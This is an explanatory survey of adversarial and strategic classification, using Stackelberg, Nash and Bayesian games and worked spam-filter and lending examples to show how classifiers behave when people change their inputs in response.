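# Stackelberg and Bayesian games for training classifiers against adversaries and strategic users

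## Classifiers whose inputs change in response to them

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns one of a few labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", "lend" or "refuse". Its builder usually runs a learning algorithm on past cases with known labels, then estimates the error rate on other past cases that the algorithm did not see. The estimate is reliable as long as future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Research on adversarial classification and strategic classification studies uses where this condition fails because the people who supply the cases know something about the rule and have a stake in what it returns. It models the builder and those people as players in a game. In a Stackelberg game, the builder commits to a classifier first and the others react to it. In a Bayesian game, the builder knows only the probabilities of what the others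 might want or be able to do. Either model is useful if it supports a claim about the errors a classifier will make after people have reacted, and states the assumptions that the claim needs.

Spam is the standard hostile example. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes spammers who design message templates to score low on current filters, and card fraudsters who adjust the amounts they charge per transaction and per day to avoid setting off an alert. Less maliciously, loan applicants may open extra credit accounts before they apply, an example from the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025). All of these people change only their own inputs to the classifier, not the classifier itself or its training data.

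The error rate measured on a test set does not carry over once senders respond to the filter. Suppose a filter lets through 100 of the 10,000 spam messages in its test set, an error rate of 1%. Those messages were not written with this filter in mind. A sender who works out what the 100 have in common, and can make his own mail look like them, gets every message through, so the filter's error rate on his mail is 100%. If such senders account for a fifth of next month's spam and the rest still gets through at 1%, the overall error rate becomes 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 1% = 20.8%, even though the filter has not changed. The test measured how much old spam happened to fall in the filter's blind spot, but a sender trying to evade the filter cares whether a blind spot exists and how hard it is to exploit.

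Very small changes to an input can be enough to fool a classifier. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence for spam word by word as if the words were independent. When the sender could add a single word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The 50% figure had a standard deviation of 25 points over 100 repetitions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

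Digital lenders in Kenya and elsewhere compute credit scores from how people use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their limits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in which 1,557 people in Kenya used an app that imitated such a product and were offered money if it classified them as, for example, high earners. When the experimenters disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models dropped by 23% on average. A model trained to account for how difficult each behaviour is to fake lost about 8%. Participants stood to gain a modest reward rather than a loan, so the experiment is weak evidence of how hard real borrowers would try.

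### The terms, on one example

Suppose a lender judges applicants by a single score from 0 to 10. Half of the applicants would repay, with scores spread evenly from 5 to 10, and the other half would default, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 5. A threshold of 5 makes no mistakes on past data.

The *learner* is the party that chooses and deploys the classifier, here the lender; some papers write defender, leader or principal. The *adversary* is whoever changes the data in response, here the applicant, and the word implies no bad intent. A *cost function* c(x, x′) gives what the adversary pays to turn data point x into x′. Let each extra point of score cost 1, in money or trouble, and let a loan be worth 2 to anyone who gets it. The *best response* to a classifier w is then the change with the highest gain net of cost:

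BR(x; w) = the x′ that maximises gain(x′; w) − c(x, x′)

An applicant at 4 who faces a threshold of 5 would spend 1 to gain acceptance, which is worth 2, and so moves to 5. An applicant at 2 would have to spend 3, and so stays at 2. Everyone between 3 and 5 ends up at 5, and the lender accepts them all although none of them will repay.

Two quantities now come apart. With y for the correct label, and E for the average over the population, they are

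ordinary risk = E[loss(w, x, y)]

strategic risk: R(w) = E[loss(w, BR(x; w), y)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, each risk is an error rate. The ordinary risk is the error rate on the original data, and the strategic risk is the error rate on the data after people have made their best responses. The threshold of 5 has an ordinary risk of zero and a strategic risk of 20%. The classifier w appears twice in the second formula because a new threshold changes both the decisions and people's scores. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) compare the same two quantities, expressed as accuracies before and after the response.

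A lender who anticipates the applicants' response sets the threshold at 7. Applicants between 5 and 7 raise their scores to 7, while those below 5 do not find it worthwhile, so the strategic risk is zero. On the old scores, the same threshold would have refused everyone between 5 and 7, giving an ordinary risk of 20%. A test on past data therefore ranks the two thresholds in the wrong order.

The threshold of 7 and the applicants' response to it form a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the learner commits to the best choice it can make given that the adversary will see it and best-respond. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices, each made without seeing the other, from which neither side gains by deviating alone. A threshold of 6 is part of a Nash equilibrium here. Applicants who started between 4 and 6 have all moved to 6, and half of them would repay, so a lender who treats their move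 as fixed does no better by refusing them. In this equilibrium, one applicant in ten gets the wrong decision.

Applicants also differ in ways the lender can't see. Suppose that 70% of them face the cost above and the other 30% have lower costs that let them climb up to 4 points, with the same split among those who would repay and those who wouldn't. The private facts that determine an adversary's best response (its goal, budget and cost function) make up its *type*, and the 70/30 split is the lender's *prior* over types. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the learner commits knowing only the prior. The best threshold here is still 7, which gives no errors on the first type and 20% on the second, for an expected error of 6%. A threshold of 9 gives 20% on the first type and none on the second, for an expected error of 14%. Because an average over types can hide a type on which the classifier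 does badly, a guarantee about expected error is weaker than a guarantee about each type.

### Attackers and agents

The lender got its accuracy back because the people who deserved a loan responded too, but legitimate senders don't respond to a spam filter, since most of them never think about it. Suppose each message has a suspicion score, with legitimate messages spread evenly from 0 to 5 and spam, which is half of all mail, spread evenly from 5 to 10. Spammers can lower their scores by up to 2 points. If the filter blocks everything above 5, the spam that originally scored between 5 and 7 gets through, which is 20% of all mail. A threshold of 3 stops all the spam but blocks the legitimate mail between 3 and 5, which is also 20% of the total. Any threshold between 3 and 5 misclassifies 20% of mail as well, and any threshold outside that range misclassifies more.

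The examples differ in who responds to the classifier. A spammer or fraudster is an *attacker*, a malicious party whom the learner always wants to catch. A loan applicant is an *agent*, who wants a good decision and may well deserve it. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) points out that when all users want acceptance, the unqualified ones act against the system and the qualified ones in effect cooperate with it. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that, for a class of costs that depend on the distance moved, a learner who can predict users' responses exactly loses no accuracy to gaming. Much of the later literature studies what happens when the learner cannot predict them exactly.

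Recovering accuracy can increase a classifier's *social burden*, which Milli and colleagues define as the average cost that a deserving person would have to bear to be accepted. In the lending example, it rises from 0 at a threshold of 5 to 0.4 at a threshold of 7, because two fifths of the creditworthy applicants now bear an average cost of 1 to get a loan they should have had anyway. Milli and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that is more accurate after people respond than the one that is best on unmanipulated data has a higher social burden too. Social burden is not counted for a spam filter, where the harm from caution is lost mail.

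An opponent who simply wants the classifier to be wrong plays a zero-sum game, in which the learner's loss is the opponent's gain, but most attackers have other goals. Brückner and Scheffer observe that a fraudster's wish for profit is not the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to stop spam without losing real mail. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) fits the main cases into one model by giving each data point a number r, the amount it gains from being labeled +1. If r is 0 for everyone, nobody has a reason to change anything and the problem is ordinary classification. If r is 1 for everyone, all want acceptance, as the loan applicants do. If r can be 1 or −1, the model also covers the opponent who simply wants errors, for whom every data point prefers the opposite of its true label.

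All of these definitions hold the correct label y fixed while x changes. That is reasonable when the change is an unread book on a parent's shelf or an extra credit card, but false when a student gets into a college by studying harder, because studying changes the student as well as the score. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) is part of a newer line of work that drops this assumption, so one action can both raise a score and improve the outcome the score is meant to predict. When an action does both, an error rate measured against the original labels counts some correct decisions as mistakes.

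### The first filter to anticipate its evaders

The subject in its present form goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). At that time, builders of spam filters repaired them by hand each time spammers found a way around them. Methods for data that drift over time already existed, but, as Dalvi and colleagues noted, they did not let the drift depend on the classifier.

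They began by working out how a perfectly informed spammer would beat a naive Bayes filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much likelier the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the sum of the weights passes a threshold. Each change the spammer could make to a blocked message lowers the sum and has a cost, so he looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through. He makes them only if their total cost is less than a delivered message is worth to him. Finding the cheapest set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance, but dynamic programming with rounded weights quickly finds a good approximation. When the spammer can only add words, all at the same cost, he starts with those that most strongly indicate legitimate mail.

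The anticipating filter runs this calculation backwards. Write A(x) for what the spammer turns message x into. The probability of seeing a message x′ from a spammer is then

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over all x with A(x) = x′

The filter uses this sum instead of the ordinary estimate and otherwise proceeds as before. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, since legitimate senders do not react.

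Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units of utility for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word changed, so he could change about 20 words before the losses cancelled the gain. The counts below come from the runs in which the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times its penalty for missing a spam message.

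| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When spammers add words to their messages, the ordinary filter misses all of the spam instead of a fifth of it, and the anticipating filter recovers the whole loss. The anticipating filter also blocks less legitimate mail than the ordinary filter did on unaltered data. According to the paper, this is because such a spammer rarely sends recognisable spam unaltered, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be innocent than it was before.

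The word "positive" can mean something different in later work than it does in these results. Dalvi and colleagues use it for malicious messages, so their false positive is a real email that the filter blocked. In Milli and colleagues, and in most work on loans and admissions, a positive decision is an acceptance, and a false positive is, for example, a loan to somebody who will default. Spammers therefore try to turn positives into negatives, while applicants try to turn negatives into positives.

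The 93 is not guaranteed, because the simulated spammer prepares his messages against the ordinary filter and never gets to respond to the new one. Dalvi and colleagues chose this order of play because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, which made computing a Nash equilibrium look hopeless. They also ran the game for more rounds, and in each one the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and evaded that model. In the version where spammers add words, the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values. Words that spammers added heavily in one round counted as suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them, and after a round out of use the words looked innocent again.

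Dalvi and colleagues also assume that each side knows all of the other's costs and payoffs. Rios Insua and colleagues call this unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to conceal them. Dalvi and colleagues left incomplete information and multiple simultaneous adversaries to future work. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek soon dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer later let the sender respond to the filter that the learner actually deploys. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) applied the same order of moves to school admissions, where parents might buy many books if a model counted them.

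## Choosing who moves first and what each side knows

Modelling a classifier and its adversary as a game first requires deciding whether the adversary sees the classifier before acting. A Stackelberg game assumes that he does. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider this assumption pessimistic for email and card fraud, because email providers and card companies don't fully disclose their defences. They recommend a Stackelberg game if the adversary can find out about the classifier before choosing his data, and a simultaneous-move game if he can't. If the learner keeps adding new attacks to its training data, they would use a repeated simultaneous-move game.

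### Both sides moving at once

Brückner and Scheffer, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, set out the simultaneous version, the Nash prediction game, in 2009. The learner picks the weights w of a linear classifier. A single player who stands for all senders, honest and dishonest, picks a changed version x′ of the training messages x. In the 2012 form of the game, each side wants to minimise its own cost:

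learner's cost = Σ aᵢ · loss_L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L · Ω_L(w)

senders' cost = Σ bᵢ · loss_S(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_S · Ω_S(x, x′)

The factors aᵢ and bᵢ give the importance of message i to each side, and each set adds up to 1. Ω_L penalises large weights, the usual guard against fitting the training data too closely. Ω_S penalises the senders for moving away from their original text, since a sales pitch stops working if it changes too much. The numbers ρ_L and ρ_S set the strength of these two terms, called regularisers. The learner deploys the weights from a Nash equilibrium of this game.

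An equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the regularisers are smooth and strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set of options. Brückner and colleagues need further conditions to prove that there is only one. The two losses must have the same curvature at every prediction, which holds if the learner uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)) for a prediction z and the senders use its mirror image, log(1 + e^(yz)). Either the two sides must attach the same importance to each message, or the cost of changing one message must not depend on changes to the others. The regularisers must also be strong enough:

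ρ_L · ρ_S > τ² · (Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (λ_L · λ_S)

Here λ_L and λ_S are the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers, and τ is the largest size of the average of the two losses' slopes. For the mirrored logistic losses, τ is below 1/2. With 1,000 equally important messages and regularisers equal to half a squared distance, it is enough for the product of ρ_L and ρ_S to reach 0.00025. If senders face only a small penalty for distorting their mail, say ρ_S = 0.001, the learner needs a ρ_L of at least 0.25 to meet this condition. A smaller ρ_S would require a larger ρ_L, which makes the learner fit the old mail less closely.

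The 2009 paper claimed a unique equilibrium under weaker conditions. It required convex losses, one rising and the other falling with the prediction, and strictly convex regularisers, but it set no minimum regularisation strength. Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 conditions replaced that theorem.

When the equilibrium is not unique, two rational players can choose strategies from different equilibria. In the lending example, where applicants above 5 would repay and everyone is willing to climb up to 2 points, every threshold from 6 to 7 belongs to a Nash equilibrium. If the lender sets the threshold at 7 while the applicants expect 6, those who started between 4 and 6 climb to 6, and the lender refuses them along with those who already stood between 6 and 7. It wrongly refuses 20% of the population, although its error is at most 10% at any equilibrium in that range. Brückner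 and colleagues note that such a mismatch can cause either side an arbitrarily large loss.

A game may also have no equilibrium. In the spam example, with legitimate mail below 5 and spam above it, suppose that a spammer loses 1 unit of utility for each point by which he lowers a message's score and gains 2 if the message is delivered. Against a threshold of 5, spammers lower scores between 5 and 7 to exactly 5, since they gain nothing by going further. The provider can then catch all of this spam by lowering the threshold very slightly, and the spammers respond by lowering their scores to the new threshold. Once the threshold has fallen to about 4, catching the spam there would mean blocking all the legitimate mail between 4 and 5. The provider now does better to let that spam through and return to 5, and the cycle repeats. Each new threshold misclassifies at most 10% of the mail the provider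 has just received, but 20% of all mail once the spammers have reacted.

Even a unique equilibrium protects the learner only if the adversary behaves as the model assumes. The model has both players move without seeing the other's choice, but a spammer can open an account with the provider and watch which of his test messages arrive. He can then best-respond to the deployed weights, and weights that were optimal against the equilibrium data may be a poor choice for a learner who has to commit first. The model also assumes that the players know each other's cost functions. Brückner and Scheffer show that an adversary willing to accept a loss in order to hurt the learner can leave the learner worse off with the equilibrium classifier than with the minimax classifier, which minimizes the learner's worst-case cost. Minimax is safer when the learner knows nothing about its opponent's goals, but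 it guards against attacks that a profit-seeking opponent would never launch. Nash logistic regression, the equilibrium classifier with logistic loss, became a baseline for later spam filters.

### What commitment buys

A learner who commits first can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided that the other side breaks ties in the learner's favor. Each equilibrium pairs a classifier with a best response to it, so the learner could announce that classifier and expect the same response. Often it can do better by announcing a different classifier, as the lender does by committing to 7 instead of settling at 6. In the spam example, the simultaneous game has no equilibrium, but the provider can commit to any threshold from 3 to 5 and know that its error rate will be 20%.

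Ties matter because an adversary may have several best responses that are equally good for him but affect the learner very differently. Suppose defaulters with a score of exactly 5 face a threshold of 7. If reaching it costs them 2 and the loan is worth 2, they gain nothing either way, but the lender's errors depend on what they do. Game theorists often assume that ties go in the leader's favour and call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual justification is that the leader can remove the tie by adjusting its commitment a little. For example, a threshold of 7.01 keeps these defaulters out, though it also excludes the few good applicants between 5 and 5.01. Other work fixes a tie-breaking rule instead. In Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, an agent stays put if the classifier already accepts him or if no change within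 his reach would help, and otherwise picks among the accepted points by a fixed rule. A guarantee that assumes ties go in the learner's favour doesn't cover an adversary who breaks them against the learner.

Ties stop mattering in a zero-sum game, since every best response hurts the learner equally. Write L(w, a) for the learner's loss when it plays w and the adversary plays a. Then

max over a of (min over w of L(w, a)) ≤ min over w of (max over a of L(w, a))

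The left side is the learner's loss if it moves second, and the right side is its loss if it moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the two are equal exactly when a Nash equilibrium exists. In that case, the learner can find its Nash strategy, Stackelberg commitment and minimax strategy by solving the same problem.

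The spam example becomes zero-sum if spammers can lower scores by up to 2 points without penalty and care only about causing errors. They then lower all their mail by 2 points, to between 3 and 8. No threshold can then misclassify less than 20% of mail, and any threshold from 3 to 5 misclassifies exactly 20%. The spammers can't raise the error above 20% against any of these thresholds. The provider therefore gets the same result whether it moves before the spammers, after them or at the same time. If each point reduces the spammers' payoff, as in the earlier version, the game is no longer zero-sum and the equilibrium no longer exists.

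Brückner and Scheffer treat a case in between, in which the two losses are exact opposites but each side also has its own regulariser. If such a game has a unique Nash equilibrium, the learner can find it by solving a zero-sum game with this joint cost:

loss + learner's regulariser − adversary's regulariser

The subtraction does not change the learner's best response because the learner takes the adversary's move as given and so cannot affect the last term. A learner who commits first can affect that term because its move determines how much distortion the adversary chooses. The equivalence therefore holds for simultaneous play but may not hold for a Stackelberg game.

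### Retraining until nothing changes

Many operators neither commit to a classifier for good nor solve for an equilibrium. They retrain on the latest data whenever performance drops. Research on performative prediction, which studies models whose deployment changes the data they go on to meet, separates two things that such an operator might reach. Let D(w) be the distribution of data that follows the deployment of w. In the definitions given by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*,

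w is *stable* if no other classifier has a lower risk on D(w)

w is *optimal* if no other classifier v has a lower risk on its own D(v)

When people best-respond to a classifier w, its risk on the resulting distribution D(w) is the strategic risk. An optimal classifier is then the learner's Stackelberg commitment, and a stable classifier is the learner's strategy in a Nash equilibrium.

The lender example shows how far apart the stable and optimal thresholds can be. Suppose the lender starts with a threshold of 5 and retrains in small steps. Nearly all the applicants clustered at the threshold would default, so the lender raises it slightly. Applicants then cluster at the new threshold, and the share who would repay grows with each step until it reaches half at 6. The lender then has no reason in its data to raise the threshold further, so it stops there, short of the optimal threshold of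 7.

Stability and optimality don't imply each other in general. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that repeated retraining finds a stable classifier if the loss is convex enough and the population's reaction is smooth enough, and that under some assumptions a stable classifier is close to an optimal one. Stability is much easier to check, because the operator only has to retrain on the data that followed deployment and see whether the classifier changes. To check optimality, the operator would have to know how every other classifier would perform on the data that deploying it would produce, and records of past cases don't contain this information.

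### How fast retraining reverses the order

The speed of retraining can also decide who leads. Zrnic and colleagues imagine a provider that retrains its spam filter every couple of hours while spammers adapt once a week. A spammer's clicks for the week then depend on a filter that has already been retrained on his new template, so he should choose the template that leads to the filter most favourable to him. This makes the spammers the leaders and the provider the follower. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers best-respond to it and the provider leads, as in the usual model. Ride-sharing drivers have exploited a fast-learning pricing algorithm in the same way, by logging off together until it raised fares.

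For a learner that adapts more slowly than the agents, Zrnic and colleagues analyse a method that deploys slightly perturbed classifiers and moves towards those with lower measured losses. Its total excess loss over T deployments grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average excess shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the strategic risk is convex and that the agents learn to respond well between deployments. When the learner adapts faster than the agents, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the agents lead. Both results require the two sides to adapt at very different speeds and the learner to be able to tell how fast the agents adapt.

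A learner may prefer to follow. In a one-feature version of their regression example, people have a true feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is β times that feature plus noise. Everyone can add up to B to the feature, and the learner predicts θ times what it sees. If all of them add m, the best-fitting θ is β/(1 + m²), and the manipulation raises each prediction by

βm / (1 + m²)

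This gain is largest at m = 1. Agents who lead stop there even if they could go further, because the learner would respond to a larger shift by giving the feature less weight. With β = 1 and B = 2, both sides do better when the agents lead than when the learner does. The learner's loss above the unavoidable noise is 0.25 instead of 0.4, and the agents gain 0.5 instead of 0.4. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side loses from this order in logistic regression either. In their simulations, the advantage disappears when budgets are small or when most people have positive labels.

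The regression result depends largely on the model having no constant term. With one, the learner could subtract a shift that everyone shares, and the order of play would make no difference. The analysis also treats the agents as one player. A single spammer among thousands barely affects the retrained filter and so has little reason to hold back, and the drivers had to coordinate.

### Guessing at a hidden classifier

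If a classifier is kept secret, people may still respond to their guess of what it is. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the example of a German platform that collected donated data from the public to try to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. They define the *price of opacity* as a classifier's error when people respond to their estimate of it, minus its error when they respond to the classifier itself. If the price is positive, the learner would do better to publish the classifier. The lending example shows how much a small misjudgment can matter.

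| Threshold in use | Threshold applicants believe in | Error rate | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0% | |
| 7 | 6.8 | 20% | +20 points |
| 7 | 7.2 | 2% | +2 points |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0% | −20 points |
| 5 | 5.2 | 18% | −2 points |

Only 2% of applicants have original scores between 6.8 and 7, where the two rules disagree. Yet believing the threshold is 6.8 changes the decision for 20%, because everyone who raises their score stops in that gap. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision changes the *enlargement set* and prove that all of them would be accepted under transparency and refused under opacity. Secrecy hurts the lender when the threshold is 7, because these are good applicants whom it relied on to raise their scores, but helps when the threshold is 5, because they are defaulters. Hiding the rule can therefore do the most harm to a lender that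 has already allowed for gaming.

The price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set's share of the population is more than twice the classifier's error rate under transparency. Opacity corrects errors only on the unqualified members of the set. The transparent classifier wrongly accepts these people, so their share of the population can't exceed its error rate. Everyone else in the set is qualified, and opacity adds an error for each of them. If the set's share is more than twice the old error rate, the new errors must outnumber the corrected ones.

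Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The lender used the robust learning algorithm of Hardt and colleagues, and simulated borrowers either knew the resulting rule or inferred it from past decisions. When borrowers knew the rule, its accuracy nearly matched the 84% that a standard classifier reached on unmanipulated data. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When borrowers saw few decisions, the lender also refused roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have accepted had they known the rule. Borrowers with few connections on the site see fewer decisions, so secrecy hurts them most. The labels were Prosper's own risk scores, not repayments, so the experiment measures agreement with Prosper's judgment and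 not losses on loans.

Jagadeesan and others (2021) modelled a milder kind of ignorance. Their agents best-respond to the true classifier shifted by a random amount, according to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024). If the lender's threshold is 7 but half of the applicants see 6.8 and the other half see 7.2, the lender misclassifies 11% of them, even though their perceptions are right on average.

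Hiding the classifier causes trouble because the learner no longer knows what people are responding to. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the usual learning guarantees would carry over if the learner could predict the belief people would form under each possible classifier. Publishing the classifier is the simplest way for the learner to know what people believe about it.

### Releasing part of the truth

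A learner can also publish something in between, such as the list of features it uses without their weights. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* studies this case. In Bayesian Stackelberg games the learner has a prior over the adversary's type, but in this paper the agents share a prior over the classifiers the learner might be using. The learner knows this prior, everyone's costs and the true labels, and announces a set of classifiers that must include the real one. Agents rule out all classifiers outside the set, rescale their probabilities, and choose the change to their features that maximizes their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change. If several changes are equally good, they choose the lowest-cost one.

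In an example from Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of applicants are qualified and start at point x₁, while the rest are unqualified and start at x₂. Being accepted adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, moving from x₂ to x₁ subtracts 3/4, and moving from x₁ to x₂ subtracts 2. The learner uses h₁, which accepts only applicants at x₁. Applicants don't know this, and think the learner is equally likely to be using h₁, h₂, which accepts only those at x₂, or h₃, which accepts nobody.

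If the learner reveals h₁, the unqualified agents move to x₁ at a cost of 3/4 and are accepted, so the learner's accuracy is 2/3. No other classifier on the list would do better under full disclosure. If the learner announces only that the classifier is h₁ or h₂, an unqualified agent has a one-in-two chance of acceptance at either point and gains nothing by moving. Everyone therefore stays put, and h₁ classifies them all correctly. Revealing nothing would also keep everyone in place, since each point would then have a one-in-three chance of acceptance. The example shows that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure, but not that it can beat secrecy.

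It can beat both when people believe that a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in some interval. For example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, everyone above 0.5 is qualified, raising a score costs 1 per point, and the deployed threshold is 1. People believe that the threshold is between 0 and 1.8.

- If the learner reveals the threshold, everyone below 1 climbs to it, and the learner wrongly accepts the quarter of the population below 0.5.
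- If it reveals nothing, each point climbed adds less to the chance of acceptance than it costs. Nobody moves, and the learner wrongly refuses the quarter between 0.5 and 1.
- If it announces that the threshold is between 0.9 and 1.5, everyone above 0.5 who is not yet at 1.5 climbs there to be certain of passing. Everyone below 0.5 stays, and there are no errors.

The same reasoning gives the general solution for uniform priors. If the announced interval is at least 1 point wide, no one moves. If it is narrower, everyone within 1 point of its upper end moves to that end. The learner should therefore place the upper end as close as it can to 1 point above the true qualification line, then check whether announcing nothing would do better.

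In this example, the learner could have achieved the same result by deploying and publishing a threshold of 1.5. Partial release helps only because the model holds the deployed classifier fixed. This objection does not apply to another of Cohen and colleagues' examples. Scores again run from 0 to 2, but only people above 1.9 are qualified, so a published threshold would have to be 2.9 to select only them, which is off the scale. The best published threshold is 2, with an error rate of 45%. Suppose instead that people believe the threshold is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10% probability. Those below 1.8 who climb stop at 1.8, where the true threshold of 2 still excludes them. Only people above 1.9 find it worthwhile to move up to 2, so the error rate is zero. The learner does best here by announcing only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, which people already believed.

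For arbitrary priors, finding the best announcement is NP-hard even when applicants differ only in a single score. The proof uses announcements that include thresholds far out of reach, which lower applicants' confidence in the real one. Getting that confidence exactly right is as hard as picking numbers from a list that add up to half its total. For n equally likely thresholds, Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows as n³. They also show that, when the threshold is no lower than the true qualification line, full disclosure always minimises wrongful refusals, and silence never produces more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure. A lender that wants to avoid defaults may therefore stay silent, while a school that wants to avoid rejecting good students may disclose its threshold.

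*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) lets the learner choose the classifier and the published set together, under a regulation that requires only partial disclosure. It also concludes that full disclosure can help the learner but is not always the best policy.

All of these gains from vagueness depend on what people believe, and repeated use of a classifier gives them evidence about it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines a learner who hides each new classifier from people, who respond instead to a weighted average of past ones. Secrecy multiplies the learner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight that people's memory keeps from one round to the next, or by the largest number of distinct cases that can be made to look like a single one. For γ = 0.9, the first factor is ten. A learner who draws its classifier at random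 in each round must also choose how much to reveal. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result about this learner's regret, which is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed classifier, with people's responses recomputed for that classifier. If people see only the probabilities, the regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If they see the drawn classifier before they respond, the learner can keep the regret growing more slowly than that.

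## Modelling what the adversary wants and what changes cost

To predict the adversary's best response, the learner needs a gain function and a cost function, as well as an assumption about what the adversary knows about the classifier. A learner who doesn't specify a cost function still assumes one implicitly. Björkegren and colleagues point out that using a feature in the ordinary way treats it as infinitely costly to change, while dropping it because people could fake it treats faking as costless. For most behaviour, the cost of changing it is somewhere between these extremes.

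### What counts as success

Let g be what success is worth to the adversary, and t a number that he would like the model to output. Three common goals are then

any error: gain = g if w(x′) ≠ y, otherwise 0

a favourable decision: gain = g if w accepts x′, otherwise 0

a target value: gain = −(prediction at x′ − t)²

A saboteur who wants to discredit a system has the first goal. Spammers and loan applicants have the second. A household has the third if it wants its estimated income to fall just under the limit for a benefit.

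Confusing the first two can lead to a poor choice of classifier. In the lending example, a threshold of 7 makes no errors because applicants want loans. If they wanted errors, the creditworthy ones between 7 and 9 would lower their scores to be refused, those between 5 and 7 would stay put, and the error rate would be 40%. Every threshold from 3 to 7 gives the same error rate against saboteurs, and none gives a lower one. A lender who prepares for saboteurs therefore has no reason to prefer 7 to 5, although 7 is much better against applicants who want loans.

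### Four families of cost

The simplest cost grows with the square of the distance moved:

c(x, x′) = k · ‖x′ − x‖²

Suppose a linear classifier accepts x when w·x ≥ b. The cheapest way in for someone it refuses is a straight line to the boundary, of length d = (b − w·x) / ‖w‖. He takes it if k·d² is less than g, and otherwise stays put. An adversary with a target value closes part of the gap between his present score and t:

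x′ = x + (t − w·x) · w / (k + ‖w‖²)

If k equals ‖w‖², the adversary goes halfway. Squared distance treats all features alike, so converting one of them from dollars to cents unintentionally changes the modelled adversary. It also puts almost no penalty on small changes, since moving a tenth of the distance incurs a hundredth of the penalty.

A cost matrix C lets features differ:

c(x, x′) = ½ (x′ − x)ᵀ C (x′ − x)

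Each number on the diagonal of C sets the price of one feature. The numbers off the diagonal record whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. If people receive the score β·x itself, for example as a payment or a credit limit, their best response is

x′ = x + C⁻¹β

Against a yes-or-no classifier, someone whose score is s below the threshold moves by s · C⁻¹w / (wᵀC⁻¹w), at a cost of s² / (2wᵀC⁻¹w). For example, suppose two features have weights of 1 and cost coefficients of 1 and 4. A person who is 1 below the threshold raises the first feature by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, at a cost of 0.4. Some models use the square root of the quadratic expression, which is a norm. The direction of movement is then the same, but a person whose payoff is the score itself either doesn't move or moves without limit.

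If everyone has the same cost matrix C, manipulation raises everyone's score by the same amount, βᵀC⁻¹β, and a learner that predicts a number can subtract it. If the matrices differ, manipulation can make predictions less accurate, because the learner can't distinguish people whose scores are naturally high from people who can raise their scores easily. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can even improve predictions if the people who find it easy are the ones the learner is meant to identify.

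Under any cost matrix, lowering a feature costs as much as raising it. That is wrong for the parents who buy books to impress a school, since they could give the books away for nothing. Hardt and colleagues use *separable* costs for such cases:

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x))

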